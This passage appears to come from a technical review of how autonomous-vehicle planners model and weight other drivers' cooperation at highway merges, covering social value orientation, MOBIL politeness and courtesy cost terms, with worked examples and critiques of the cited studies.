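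Other researchers also grade the reaction itself. *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (2019) describes a different model that is also called Cooperative-IDM, in which a car multiplies its response to a projected car by a fixed weight. The planner of Arbabi and colleagues similarly adds a driver's responses to the car ahead and to the ramp car, each multiplied by an estimated level of attention. However, their simulated drivers follow the C-IDM and either yield or pass, so the planner uses a graded model to predict binary behavior.

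A discrete model can also distinguish gentle from hard braking. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) use a short list of intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and divide each into "modes". A driver who yields, for example, may slow gradually or brake suddenly. The earlier Carnegie Mellon models, which Dolan and Lyu had both worked on, did not subdivide intentions this way.

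The vehicle updates its beliefs about whether the driver will yield and, if so, how. Suppose it initially considers yielding and not yielding equally likely, and the two ways of yielding, gradual slowing and sudden braking, equally likely. It then observes a movement with a likelihood of 0.8 under gradual slowing, 0.1 under sudden braking and 0.2 under not yielding. The average likelihood under yielding is 0.45, so the probability of yielding rises to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. Given yielding, the probability of gradual slowing rises to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. The planner can now expect a small gap that opens slowly.

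Chakravarty and colleagues also have the vehicle choose actions that should make its belief more certain, within a limit on risk. In simulations of lane merging and of intersections without signals, their method succeeded more often and finished sooner than the existing methods they compared it with. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the modes contributed.

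## Concern for the other driver as a weight on costs

A cooperation level or a list of intentions describes what a driver does at a merge, but not why. Other models explain the decision by what each driver stands to gain or lose. A main-lane driver who brakes loses some time and comfort but spares the ramp driver some trouble. The hidden variable in these models is the weight the main-lane driver gives to the ramp driver's benefit. The main-lane driver yields if that benefit, multiplied by the weight, exceeds their own loss of time and comfort.

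### Social value orientation

Psychologists study how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and they call a person's preference social value orientation. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on automated merging from a ramp, traces the usual notation to a ring diagram by Griesinger and colleagues. The reward to oneself is on the horizontal axis and the reward to the other person on the vertical axis. A person's orientation is the angle φ between the horizontal axis and a line from the center. The person picks the action with the highest utility:

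$$U = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the two people's payoffs. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied this formula to drivers. They name four points on the scale:

- competitive, about −45°: the driver wants to do better than the other person;
- egoistic, about 0°: only the driver's own payoff counts;
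- prosocial, about 45°: both payoffs count equally;
- altruistic, about 90°: only the other person's payoff counts.

The cited psychological studies classify roughly half of people as prosocial and 40% as egoistic. If drivers are like the participants in those studies, a model that assumes everyone is selfish is wrong about at least half of them.

The angle is mainly a convenient way to write a ratio. For angles below 90°, dividing the utility by cos φ doesn't change which action is best, and it leaves the driver's own payoff plus tan φ times the other's. At 20°, a driver counts a loss to the other person at about 0.36 of its size. (The social angle that Wang, Jin and colleagues calculated for lane changes has the same name, but it is a ratio of distances travelled and not a weight on payoffs.)

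### Politeness in the MOBIL rule

Traffic modelers were already using such a weight in MOBIL, a rule that decides when a simulated car changes lanes. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give the rule as two conditions, and a driver changes lanes only if both hold:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

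$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o\big) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

where

- $a_c$, $a_n$ and $a_o$ are the current accelerations of the car that may change lanes, the car that would be behind it in the new lane, and the car behind it now;
- the same symbols with a tilde are the accelerations after the change, which a car-following formula such as the IDM supplies;
- $b_{\text{safe}}$ is the hardest braking that the driver may impose on the new follower;
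- $p$ is the politeness factor;
- $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold that prevents lane changes for a trivial gain.

Suppose a driver would gain 0.8 m/s² by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 1.0 m/s², and the old follower would gain 0.2 m/s². With a threshold of 0.2 m/s², the driver changes lanes if 0.8 − 0.8p is greater than 0.2, which is true when p is below 0.75. Modelers typically set p between 0 and 0.5, and a driver with any value in that range would change lanes here.

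The politeness factor p plays the same role as tan φ, so a p of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 27°. Their signs also match. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes positive values of p as altruism, zero as egoism and negative values as aggressiveness. According to Treiber and Kesting, most other lane-changing models amount to setting p to zero.

MOBIL is of limited use for predicting who yields at a ramp. Its politeness factor, p, describes the driver who changes lanes, and the rule doesn't make a main-lane driver open a gap. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) also applies the second condition only to discretionary lane changes. A ramp driver must change lanes, so only the safety condition, which doesn't contain p, would apply.

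### When a graded weight gives a graded response

An angle can take any value, but the driver's response may still be all or nothing. Suppose a main-lane driver can only yield or not yield. Yielding costs the driver 1 and gives the ramp driver 2. Not yielding costs the driver nothing and costs the ramp driver 1. The driver yields if

$$-\cos\varphi + 2\sin\varphi > -\sin\varphi$$

which simplifies to tan φ > 1/3, or φ above about 18.4°. A driver at 19° yields exactly as much as a driver at 80°.

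Now suppose that the driver can choose how hard to brake. Braking at $b$ m/s² costs the driver $b^2/2$, because hard braking is disproportionately unpleasant, and gives the ramp driver a benefit of $b$. The utility is $b\sin\varphi - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\cos\varphi$, which is highest at

$$b = \tan\varphi$$

| Angle φ | If the driver can only yield or not | If the driver can choose how hard to brake |
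|---|---|---|
| −45° | Doesn't yield | Speeds up at 1.00 m/s² |
| 0° | Doesn't yield | Keeps the same speed |
| 18° | Doesn't yield | Brakes at 0.32 m/s² |
| 19° | Yields | Brakes at 0.34 m/s² |
| 45° | Yields | Brakes at 1.00 m/s² |
| 60° | Yields | Brakes at 1.73 m/s² |

The preference is equally fine-grained in both cases, but it produces a graded response only when the action is graded, as in the second. The second case can represent a driver who reliably makes a little room, which neither a two-valued intention nor the cooperation level $c$ can do. Its braking needs a cap because it grows without limit as φ approaches 90°.

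Drivers with graded preferences could still fall into two groups in real traffic, even when they can choose how hard to brake, because the ramp driver may need a certain amount of room and gain nothing from a smaller gap. Suppose the ramp driver gains 1 if the main-lane driver brakes at 1 m/s² or harder, and nothing otherwise. Main-lane drivers above about 26.6° then all brake at exactly 1 m/s², and those below it don't brake at all.

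### Estimating the angle from recorded merges

Schwarting and colleagues estimate a driver's angle by testing many candidates. For each one, they predict the path that would give the driver the highest utility and compare it with the path the driver is actually taking. The closer the match, the more likely the angle. In these predictions, each driver's best path depends on what the other driver is about to do.

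The method requires an estimate of each driver's payoffs apart from any concern for the other driver. The researchers learned these payoffs from the NGSIM recordings by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for payoffs that would make the observed behavior the best choice. They then predicted the paths of drivers in 92 merges on US 101. The table gives the mean squared error in position relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

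| Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.00 |
| Interaction, every driver egoistic | 0.95 |
| Interaction, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Interaction, angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Most of the 25% improvement comes from the angle, since interaction between selfish drivers accounts for only about 5 points. The 25% is a reduction in squared error, so the typical miss in distance is about 13% shorter. The improvement also doesn't prove that the angle captures concern for others, because fitting an extra number to each driver would improve most models somewhat, whatever the number meant.

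The vehicle can estimate the angle only while the two cars affect each other, because a selfish driver and an altruist drive alike when their actions make no difference to anyone else. In one simulated merge, the automated vehicle was in the lane that ends and the other driver had a true angle of 80°. The estimate was poor at first, quickly settled near 80° as the vehicle approached the end of its lane, and drifted away again after the merge. Schwarting and colleagues' vehicle therefore has the same problem as one that estimates $c$, because it gets a good estimate of the driver at about the time it has to commit.

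### Forced merging with four types of driver

*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete merging system based on social value orientation. The automated vehicle is on the ramp and must merge before the lane ends.

The system starts with a model of how other drivers behave. A driver's personal reward is zero in a collision. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of three things: time to collision with the car ahead, progress along the road, and low effort, meaning few changes of speed or lane. The driver then combines this reward with those of the drivers nearby:

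$$R = \theta_1\, r_{\text{own}} + \theta_2\, r_{\text{others}}$$

The two weights depend on the driver's orientation, but Li and colleagues don't use an angle. They allow four categories:

| Category | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | 1/2 | −1/2 |

This table has no entry for a driver at 20°, who cares a little about others. In the braking example, the egoistic, prosocial and competitive types could only keep their speed, brake at 1 m/s² or speed up at 1 m/s².

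The actions are coarser still. A driver can keep going, speed up, slow down or move one lane left or right, and in the tests the only rate for speeding up and slowing down is 6 m/s². Li and colleagues chose that figure because accelerations in highD range from −6 to 6 m/s², but it means that a driver who slows down to yield always brakes as hard as in an emergency. They note that the model could include more levels. The probability of each action, however, varies smoothly. It is proportional to $e^Q$, where $Q$ is the total reward the driver expects over the next few steps. If the expected reward of one action is 1 higher than that of another, the driver is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

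A Bayesian filter estimates which type of driver the vehicle has met. Each type pairs one of the four orientations with one of seven combinations of personal goals, such as "only progress" or "progress and low effort equally". An altruist's own goals don't matter, so altruists count as a single type and there are 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 types in all. After each observation, the filter updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, allowing for random disturbance in the car's movement.

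Finally, a receding-horizon controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then plans again from the new situation. In the highD tests, it plans 6 s ahead in steps of 2 s. It scores each plan by averaging over all 22 types, weighted by their probabilities, and over the actions that each type might take. It therefore uses the whole belief, unlike the Carnegie Mellon controllers that acted on the likelier intention. The automated vehicle is itself egoistic, although it models other drivers' social preferences, because its reward covers only progress and avoiding collisions.

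Li and colleagues state that the controller also does not predict how other drivers will react to its own moves. It can estimate that a driver is the type to slow down, but not that the driver will slow down because the vehicle has started to move over. The simulated drivers have a similar limitation, since they average over everything their neighbors might do. Li and colleagues specify in a later version of the paper that these possibilities all count equally, however unlikely. The benefit is that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cars.

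In one simulated merge, the automated vehicle accelerated past one car and took the space left by a second car, which had changed lanes to get more headway. A rival controller, which classifies other drivers as leaders or followers, couldn't classify the second driver, so it slowed down and merged later. Li and colleagues write that their vehicle correctly inferred the drivers' cooperative intents, but they had programmed all the drivers in this example as egoistic. The system did well here because it modeled what the drivers wanted for themselves.

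### 75 merges out of 75

highD consists mostly of car following and lane changes, but Li and colleagues found an entrance ramp in three of its 60 recordings. All three come from the same site on one Wednesday morning. They contain 75 merging vehicles, and the researchers put their automated vehicle in the starting position of each one in turn. It merged successfully all 75 times, without a collision and before the end of the ramp.

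This was a replay test, so the other cars could not respond to the automated vehicle by making room or closing a gap. In each case, a human driver had already merged among the same cars, so a usable gap existed. A planner could therefore pass the test without estimating anyone's orientation, much as Kollarčík and Hanzálek's planner managed without a variable for friendliness. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the 75 merges with the orientation estimate switched off, which would have shown whether the estimate helped. 75 successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

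Their follow-up, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (2023), replaces the five crude actions with up to 225 smooth paths, each 6 s long. The paths differ in acceleration, and some include a lane change abandoned halfway. The four categories of orientation stay the same. A few discrete traits can therefore produce many degrees of braking, whereas in the C-IDM a continuous trait produces a yes-or-no decision to yield.

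Computing the behavior of every type over so many paths takes too long while driving, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the behavioral model. A search then goes through the automated vehicle's own paths and discards any with an estimated collision probability above 0.5, which is a lenient limit. A risk below the limit still reduces a path's expected reward, but the reward function gives a collision zero, no worse than making no progress.

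On 6,774 recorded trajectories, the model's predictions up to 9 s ahead were off by less than 4 m on average. Li and colleagues don't compare this with a simpler prediction, such as constant speed, which can be quite accurate on a free-flowing highway. The new system again completed all 75 highD merges, 64 of them in under 5 s. It was faster than the human drivers, although this time Li and colleagues state explicitly that the recorded vehicles don't respond to its car.

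The researchers therefore added 200 runs in the Carla driving simulator, where other cars do react. They tested four probabilities that a main-lane car would yield, including zero, with 50 runs at each. A car that yielded followed the ramp car as if the ramp car were already ahead of it in the lane. The automated vehicle merged successfully in all 200 runs, usually in under 9 s, and tended to take less time when more drivers yielded.

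These runs give much better evidence than the replays did that the vehicle can merge among traffic that reacts to it. They provide little evidence about orientation, because the simulated drivers didn't have one. Each yielded or didn't at random, so the four categories only represented a yes-or-no decision. The vehicle also succeeded when the probability of yielding was zero, which suggests that it could usually find a gap without anyone's help.

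### Choosing the automated vehicle's own weight

Engineers can also give the automated vehicle a weight of its own. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested six values of a "selfishness factor" α with human drivers. The vehicle maximizes

$$R_J = \alpha R_{\text{vehicle}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{human}}$$

The vehicle ignores the human's goal at α = 1 and its own goal at α = 0. An α of 0.6 corresponds to an orientation of about 34°.

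In the test, the automated vehicle and a human-driven car started in adjacent lanes, and each had to move into the other's lane within 100 or 200 m. This was a lane swap rather than a ramp merge. The 21 participants saw the road from above and steered with a keyboard, without knowing that a computer drove the other car. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its target lane, over 325 trials in total.

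| Selfishness factor α | Human failed | Automated vehicle failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars did best at 0.6, where the humans also merged significantly sooner than with the fully selfish vehicle. The failure rates are less conclusive because each row covers only about 50 trials. The automated vehicle's 2.1% is probably one failure, and its 6.7% about four.

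Bansal and colleagues explain why the vehicle does better for itself when it gives some weight to the other driver's reward by pointing to how it predicts the human. The planner searches for the pair of plans, one for each car, that maximizes the joint reward, and it assumes that the human will follow the second plan. At α = 1, it therefore predicts that the human will act entirely for the vehicle's benefit, and it has to keep replanning when the human doesn't. At α = 0.6, it predicts a driver who also has a goal, which is closer to the truth. Because α changes both the weight on the human's reward and the accuracy of the predictions, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the weight itself. A selfish vehicle with a better model of the human might have done just as well for itself, though perhaps not for the human.

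The completely selfless vehicle (α = 0) failed for a different reason. Its objective gave no weight to which lane it was in, so once the human had merged, every remaining plan was equally good. The vehicle steered back and forth at random and missed its lane in about half the trials. Across the other five values of α, participants rated less selfish vehicles as more considerate, but they rated the completely selfless one as the least considerate of all. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people see a driver as considerate only if the driver also seems rational.

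*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) sets an angle for each automated vehicle and finds that neither extreme is best for traffic as a whole. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) limits the angle to between 0° and 45°, so the vehicle never puts the other driver's interests above its own. It weights a courtesy term by the sine of the angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the angle, or that it could change with the situation, for instance to make the vehicle more competitive during a merge.

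### What an inferred weight measures

Engineers who set φ for an automated vehicle know what it means because they also set the payoffs. Researchers running a psychology experiment set the payoffs too. But nobody knows how much a particular driver on the road minds braking, so the estimate of φ depends on the cost that the model assumes.

If the driver in the yield-or-not example is late for work, and yielding costs 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 18.4° to 45°. A driver at 40°, who is nearly prosocial, now refuses to yield. Under a model that still assumes a cost of 1, this refusal implies an angle below 18.4°, so the driver wrongly appears indifferent to the other driver.

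A graded response doesn't solve this. If braking costs $k b^2/2$, where $k$ is larger for a driver in more of a hurry, the best braking is

$$b = \frac{\tan\varphi}{k}$$

A driver who brakes at 0.5 m/s² could have an angle of 27° and a $k$ of 1, or an angle of 45° and a $k$ of 2. More observations of the same kind would only measure the ratio more precisely. To separate the angle from $k$, the vehicle has to observe the driver when nobody else is affected, for example by measuring the driver's speed on an open stretch. The personal goals in Li and colleagues' model are a sensible step in this direction because they give haste its own variable. But in their example, several combinations of goals and orientation were still plausible under the filter after a second of observation.

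Inattention causes a similar problem. A driver who hasn't noticed the ramp car behaves as if φ were zero, but a turn signal might make that driver yield, while it wouldn't make a truly egoistic driver do so.

Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (P < 0.002). The merging drivers' position may explain the difference, since a driver whose lane is about to end loses more by giving way, and competitive people seem unlikely to be more common on ramps. Unless the payoffs fully reflect that loss, it will appear in the model as a trait of the driver.

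Their main example also suggests that circumstances matter. At 2 s, a main-lane driver appeared egoistic and left too little room for the ramp car. At 5 s, the driver had dropped back and appeared more prosocial, but after the merge the driver closed the gap and appeared egoistic again. A lasting trait doesn't change twice in a few seconds, so the ramp car may have reached a position where yielding was easier for the main-lane driver. Experiments that vary the cars' starting positions can test how much this matters.

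*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* notes a more basic assumption of game-theoretic models, that people are rational and always maximize their utility. If drivers instead stick with whatever feels safe enough, the method will still find a best-fitting φ, but that φ won't correspond to anything they are weighing. This could be checked by measuring drivers' orientation with a standard psychological test and then recording how they merge. Schwarting and colleagues judged their estimates by how well they predicted paths, which doesn't show whether drivers actually weigh the other driver's costs.

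A better prediction is useful for the next few seconds of driving, whatever φ really measures. What φ measures matters more if the automated vehicle carries its estimate over to a new situation. A driver who seemed competitive on the ramp may readily make room a minute later in the main lane, and a vehicle that still expects the driver to refuse could pass up the gap the driver is opening for it.

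## Courtesy as inconvenience avoided

Engineers can build concern for other drivers into an automated vehicle, as Bansal and colleagues did with their selfishness factor. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) propose a narrower kind of concern, a courtesy term that penalizes the vehicle only if its behavior leaves another driver worse off than that driver would have been in some alternative situation. The designer has to choose that alternative, and the choice affects how much the vehicle has to accommodate other drivers.

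### Why better planners drove more aggressively

Planners that predict where other cars will go and stay out of their way can be selfish without inconveniencing other drivers. They tend to wait too long, but they don't push in. Newer planners treat driving as a game and calculate how a driver would respond to each of the vehicle's possible moves. If such a planner predicts that a main-lane driver will brake when the vehicle cuts in, it doesn't need to wait for a gap. This helps with the freezing robot problem, but Sun and colleagues point out that these vehicles also cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first.

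Better prediction would make this worse, because the vehicle optimizes only its own safety, speed and comfort. In the merge described at the start, the main-lane driver can avoid a collision by braking at 0.4 m/s². If the ramp vehicle can predict this, it gains little by speeding up, since the other driver will adjust instead.

### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues therefore add the other driver to the vehicle's cost function:

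$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{court}}, \qquad C_{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{alt}}\}$$

where

- $C_{\text{self}}$ is the vehicle's own cost;
- $C_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost if the vehicle carries out the plan;
- $C_{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the other driver could have had in the alternative situation;
- $\lambda$ is the weight on courtesy, which can be zero or any positive number.

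The vehicle plans one second ahead, in steps of 0.1 s. For each plan, it assumes the other driver will choose the response that is best for them, and it adds up the penalties. It then carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest total and plans again.

Because the penalty never falls below zero, the vehicle is not rewarded for leaving a driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, according to which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. A driver with a prosocial value orientation, by contrast, counts a gain to someone else as much as an equal loss avoided.

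They compare the driver's cost with one of three alternatives:

- The automated vehicle is absent, and the driver has the road without it.
- The automated vehicle helps fully, doing whatever is best for the driver.
- The automated vehicle carries on as before, for example at its current speed.

Suppose the driver's lowest cost would be 2 if the vehicle were absent, 1 if the vehicle helped fully and 5 if it carried on. The vehicle is considering plan A, which costs the driver 6, and plan B, which costs the driver 4 but costs the vehicle 1.5 more than plan A.

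| Alternative | Driver's best cost | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Vehicle picks B if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Helps fully | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Carries on as before | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

With a λ of 1, the vehicle picks the considerate plan under the first two alternatives and the inconsiderate one under the third.

The first two have the same threshold even though their penalties differ. The alternative cost is the same for both plans, so subtracting it doesn't change which plan has the lower cost. It can affect the choice only when a penalty reaches zero, as plan B's does in the last row. That can't happen if the alternative is full help, because no plan can be better for the other driver than the best possible help. The courtesy term then ranks plans exactly as a plain weight on the other driver's cost would, with λ in place of tan φ. The same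 holds if the alternative is an absent vehicle, unless the vehicle's presence can help the other driver.

Sun and colleagues argue that a plain weight could make the vehicle too conservative by penalizing it for costs it didn't cause. This is a good reason to prefer the third alternative but does little to support the other two.

### What drivers owe one another

If inconvenience is measured against a road without the vehicle, other drivers are entitled to the road as if the vehicle didn't exist. Sun and colleagues call this a very generous definition. On a busy highway, where every car slows others down a little, the vehicle would be counted as inconveniencing others just by being there.

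Full help is even more demanding, because failing to do someone a favor counts as inconveniencing them. A vehicle that keeps its speed in the main lane while a ramp driver runs out of road would be penalized for not having moved over.

The third alternative requires only that the vehicle not make things worse. This seems the fairest to the vehicle's passengers, and it suits drivers who have already adjusted to what the vehicle is doing. But it favors whoever is already in the way. Sun and colleagues define carrying on as repeating the last control input, which may be an acceleration, so a vehicle that has started to close a gap could treat closing it further as normal. The comparison also resets at every step, so a vehicle might become a serious nuisance through a series of small changes that each carry only a small penalty.

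The choice matters most when the automated vehicle is in the main lane, because a ramp driver could then merge freely if the vehicle were absent or helped, but might have to slow down if it carried on. Only the first two alternatives therefore give the vehicle a reason to make room. The third is closer to most traffic law, which puts the burden on the ramp driver. If the automated vehicle is on the ramp instead, the main-lane driver would usually keep their speed in all three alternatives.

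Sun and colleagues simulated a similar conflict at an intersection, where a human driver wanted to turn right as the automated vehicle approached from the left, going straight. All three versions of the vehicle were courteous by their own definitions, but it slowed to let the driver go first under the first two alternatives and went first itself under the third.

### Simulated lane changes

In the simulations closest to a ramp merge, the automated vehicle moves into a human driver's lane from the next lane. Sun and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale road and started both cars at the equivalent of 8.5 m/s. A selfish vehicle merged just ahead of the driver, who had to brake. As λ rose, the vehicle left a larger gap and the driver braked less, until the driver could keep a steady speed.

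When both cars started slightly faster, at the equivalent of 9 m/s, the selfish vehicle accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed and merged behind. The same continuous weight can therefore change the size of a gap or the order of the cars.

Merging behind the driver was easy here because the vehicle's lane didn't end. On a ramp, a vehicle that drops back may find no gap there either. The one-second horizon is also short for a highway, because a main-lane driver who can wait two seconds before braking may appear barely inconvenienced when the vehicle decides to merge.

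The simulated driver responded exactly as the vehicle predicted because both used the same cost function. These runs show that the courtesy term works as intended, but not that people would react the same way.

### Do human drivers minimize inconvenience?

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the term helps explain how people drive. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 from the NGSIM recordings, using 100 to learn the cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning and 53 to test them.

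They fitted two models. The selfish model included speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and distance to surrounding cars. The courtesy-aware model added the courtesy term. On the 53 test cases, the courtesy-aware model produced paths closer to the human ones than the selfish model did, and it left more room for the driver behind.

An extra term almost always improves the fit to the training data, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but it may not improve predictions for new cases. The test result is therefore good evidence that the term captures something about how people change lanes.

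The courtesy model's better predictions are weak evidence that drivers act out of courtesy. A driver who cuts in too closely inconveniences the person behind but also risks being hit. The selfish model represents this risk poorly because its safety feature depends only on distance, so it treats a car that is closing in fast the same as one keeping pace. The courtesy term adds the following driver's reaction, so it may improve the predictions by describing danger to the person changing lanes. Adding closing speed to the selfish model would show how much of the courtesy model's advantage remains.

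The learned weights are another reason for caution. Adding the courtesy term cut the weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration by a similar factor. The second model therefore describes a driver who is courteous but also cares much less about speed and much more about a smooth ride. The changes in these two weights could account for some of the gentler merging.

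A driver's motive may not matter for predicting the next few seconds. It matters more if a designer uses the result as evidence that people owe, or expect, a certain amount of courtesy. The test also covers only drivers changing lanes, so it doesn't show whether main-lane drivers make room for others.

### Choosing λ

The learned λ was 98,900, which is meaningful only within this model because it depends on the units and scaling of the other terms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is hard to set and suggest that designers could choose a higher weight than human drivers have, especially for vehicles without passengers.

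A planner by Speidel, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Courteous Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving*, shows how much can depend on this number. They measure inconvenience as the change in other cars' acceleration:

$$j_{\text{inter}} = \sum_{o}\left|a^{o}_{\text{without}} - a^{o}_{\text{with}}\right|$$

The sum covers every affected car $o$, and the planner uses the IDM to predict each car's acceleration with and without the automated vehicle's influence. At a simulated intersection, the automated vehicle had to turn left into the path of a car with the right of way. It waited when the weight was 50, but when the weight was 20 it went first and then accelerated quickly to reduce the effect on the other car.

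These weights are easier to interpret because the planner also penalizes the vehicle by 1 for each m/s it is below its desired speed of 7.5 m/s. Making another car brake at 1 m/s² for one second carries the same penalty as standing still for about 2.7 s at a weight of 20, or 6.7 s at a weight of 50. People can reasonably disagree about which weight is right, but expressing the weights as waiting time makes the tradeoff clear.

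Stating how much speed a vehicle will give up also makes the choice understandable. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* (Jiang, Xie and Evans, 2023) tests rules for fairness among connected vehicles. Under one of these rules, a car that will give up at most 5 m/s makes room if doing so slows it by 3 m/s.

The lack of an agreed value for λ isn't a good reason to leave the term out, though. Leaving it out sets λ to zero, which is also a choice about how much other drivers matter, and probably one few people would defend.

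### Should the vehicle copy human drivers?

Learning λ from recordings would avoid an arbitrary choice and could make the vehicle more predictable. But Sun and colleagues question whether the vehicle should necessarily optimize a model of human driving. Drivers on Interstate 80 may be less considerate than people would like automated vehicles to be.

In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) argue that when all the drivers nearby behave in a certain way, such as by pulling over for an ambulance, an automated vehicle should probably copy them, even if it hasn't detected the reason. People in their user study were surprisingly willing to tolerate the mistakes such a car might make in return for safer or more acceptable behavior. However, the study asked about the benefits of riding in the car, and a driver on the ramp might be less tolerant of a vehicle that copies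 a line of cars refusing to let anyone in.

It is also unclear which drivers to copy. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts, two in the United States and one in Germany. They report that drivers, even those without the right of way, show great courtesy, and that preferences vary significantly between cultures. The German data cover only 26 pairs at one roundabout, so its layout or traffic could explain the difference. A driver without the right of way who doesn't disrupt the other car's plans may also just be obeying the law.

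### The drivers behind

Sun and colleagues' automated vehicle is courteous to only one human driver. In one of their examples, its lane on a two-way road is blocked, so it has to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver is approaching. Another car is waiting behind the automated vehicle. With a high enough λ, the automated vehicle backs up to stop that car from pulling out and getting in the human driver's way. Sun and colleagues concede that obstructing one driver to help another in this way may not be practical on real roads.

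A milder version could happen at any ramp. Suppose an automated vehicle in the main lane can slow to let a ramp driver in. Slowing reduces the ramp driver's inconvenience by 3 units but adds 1 unit for each of the five drivers behind the vehicle. If the vehicle counts only the ramp driver's inconvenience, it makes room, even though total inconvenience rises by 2 units.

Adding up the inconvenience to all affected cars, as Speidel and colleagues do, is a natural remedy, but it can disadvantage the ramp driver. If the line of traffic is long, the combined inconvenience to the drivers in it may always exceed the inconvenience to the one person waiting. Every courteous driver who passes could then make the same calculation and leave the ramp driver waiting.

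Sun and colleagues reply that their definition makes the problem easier because the vehicle only has to avoid causing inconvenience, not maximize everyone's welfare. That helps when most drivers are unaffected. But when two drivers want incompatible things, the vehicle still has to decide whom to inconvenience, a problem Sun and colleagues leave to future work.

### Unknown costs

The courtesy term requires an accurate model of what the other driver minds. Sun and colleagues assume the vehicle has one, but as with social value orientation, observers can't separate how much a driver minds braking from other influences on the driver's behavior. If a main-lane driver minds braking twice as much as modeled, the courtesy term will be half as large as it should be, and the vehicle may cut in.

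The assumption about how drivers respond is also questionable. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) describes an experiment in which people met an automated vehicle at an intersection. The researchers learned maps of how drivers accelerate and brake depending on where the two cars are. When the vehicle adapted to the driver, 19 of the 31 groups considered showed the expected pattern of braking while the vehicle crossed, so a planner that relied on this pattern would often have been wrong.

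One response is to replace the driver's cost with something easier to observe. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* uses the squared difference between the speed limit and the speed of the human driver following the automated vehicle. This is simple to calculate, but a driver who prefers to go slowly will count as inconvenienced whatever the automated vehicle does.

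Wang and colleagues instead predict a probability for each of the other driver's possible responses. Their vehicle is courteous if these probabilities are similar to what they would be in its absence. The score is

$$R_{\text{courtesy}} = e^{-D}, \qquad D = \sum_u P_{\text{without}}(u)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{without}}(u)}{P_{\text{with}}(u)}$$

where $u$ is a possible response. The score is 1 if the vehicle has no effect and falls towards 0 as its effect grows.

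Suppose a driver would brake with a probability of 0.2 if the automated vehicle were absent. A plan that raises this probability to 0.5 scores 0.82, and one that lowers it to 0.05, sparing the driver some braking, scores only 0.87. The measure penalizes favors as well as inconvenience, whereas Sun and colleagues' term would not penalize the second plan. The measure's predictions still depend on a model of what the other driver wants.

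In the roundabout simulations, a vehicle that optimized only for courtesy kept an average of 10.3 m from the other car, compared with 8.7 m for a selfish one, and the interaction was slightly shorter (4.4 s instead of 4.6 s). The courteous vehicle braked if it started behind and sped up to clear the way sooner if it started ahead. Similarly, a ramp vehicle that hesitates may inconvenience a main-lane driver more than one that accelerates and merges.

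*Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) calculates collision risk from the cars' positions and speeds, without using other drivers' preferences. It averages the risk over the worst 10% of possible sensor errors. The vehicle must keep this risk below a fixed limit, and its controller also penalizes any remaining risk. The penalty is meant to make the vehicle courteous by giving others more space.

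In simulations where other cars followed the IDM, a larger weight on risk led to larger distances. The vehicle averaged 14.96 m/s, compared with 14.89 m/s for a version with the limit but not the extra penalty. Courtesy therefore didn't slow the vehicle down, though the difference is too small to show that courtesy helped.

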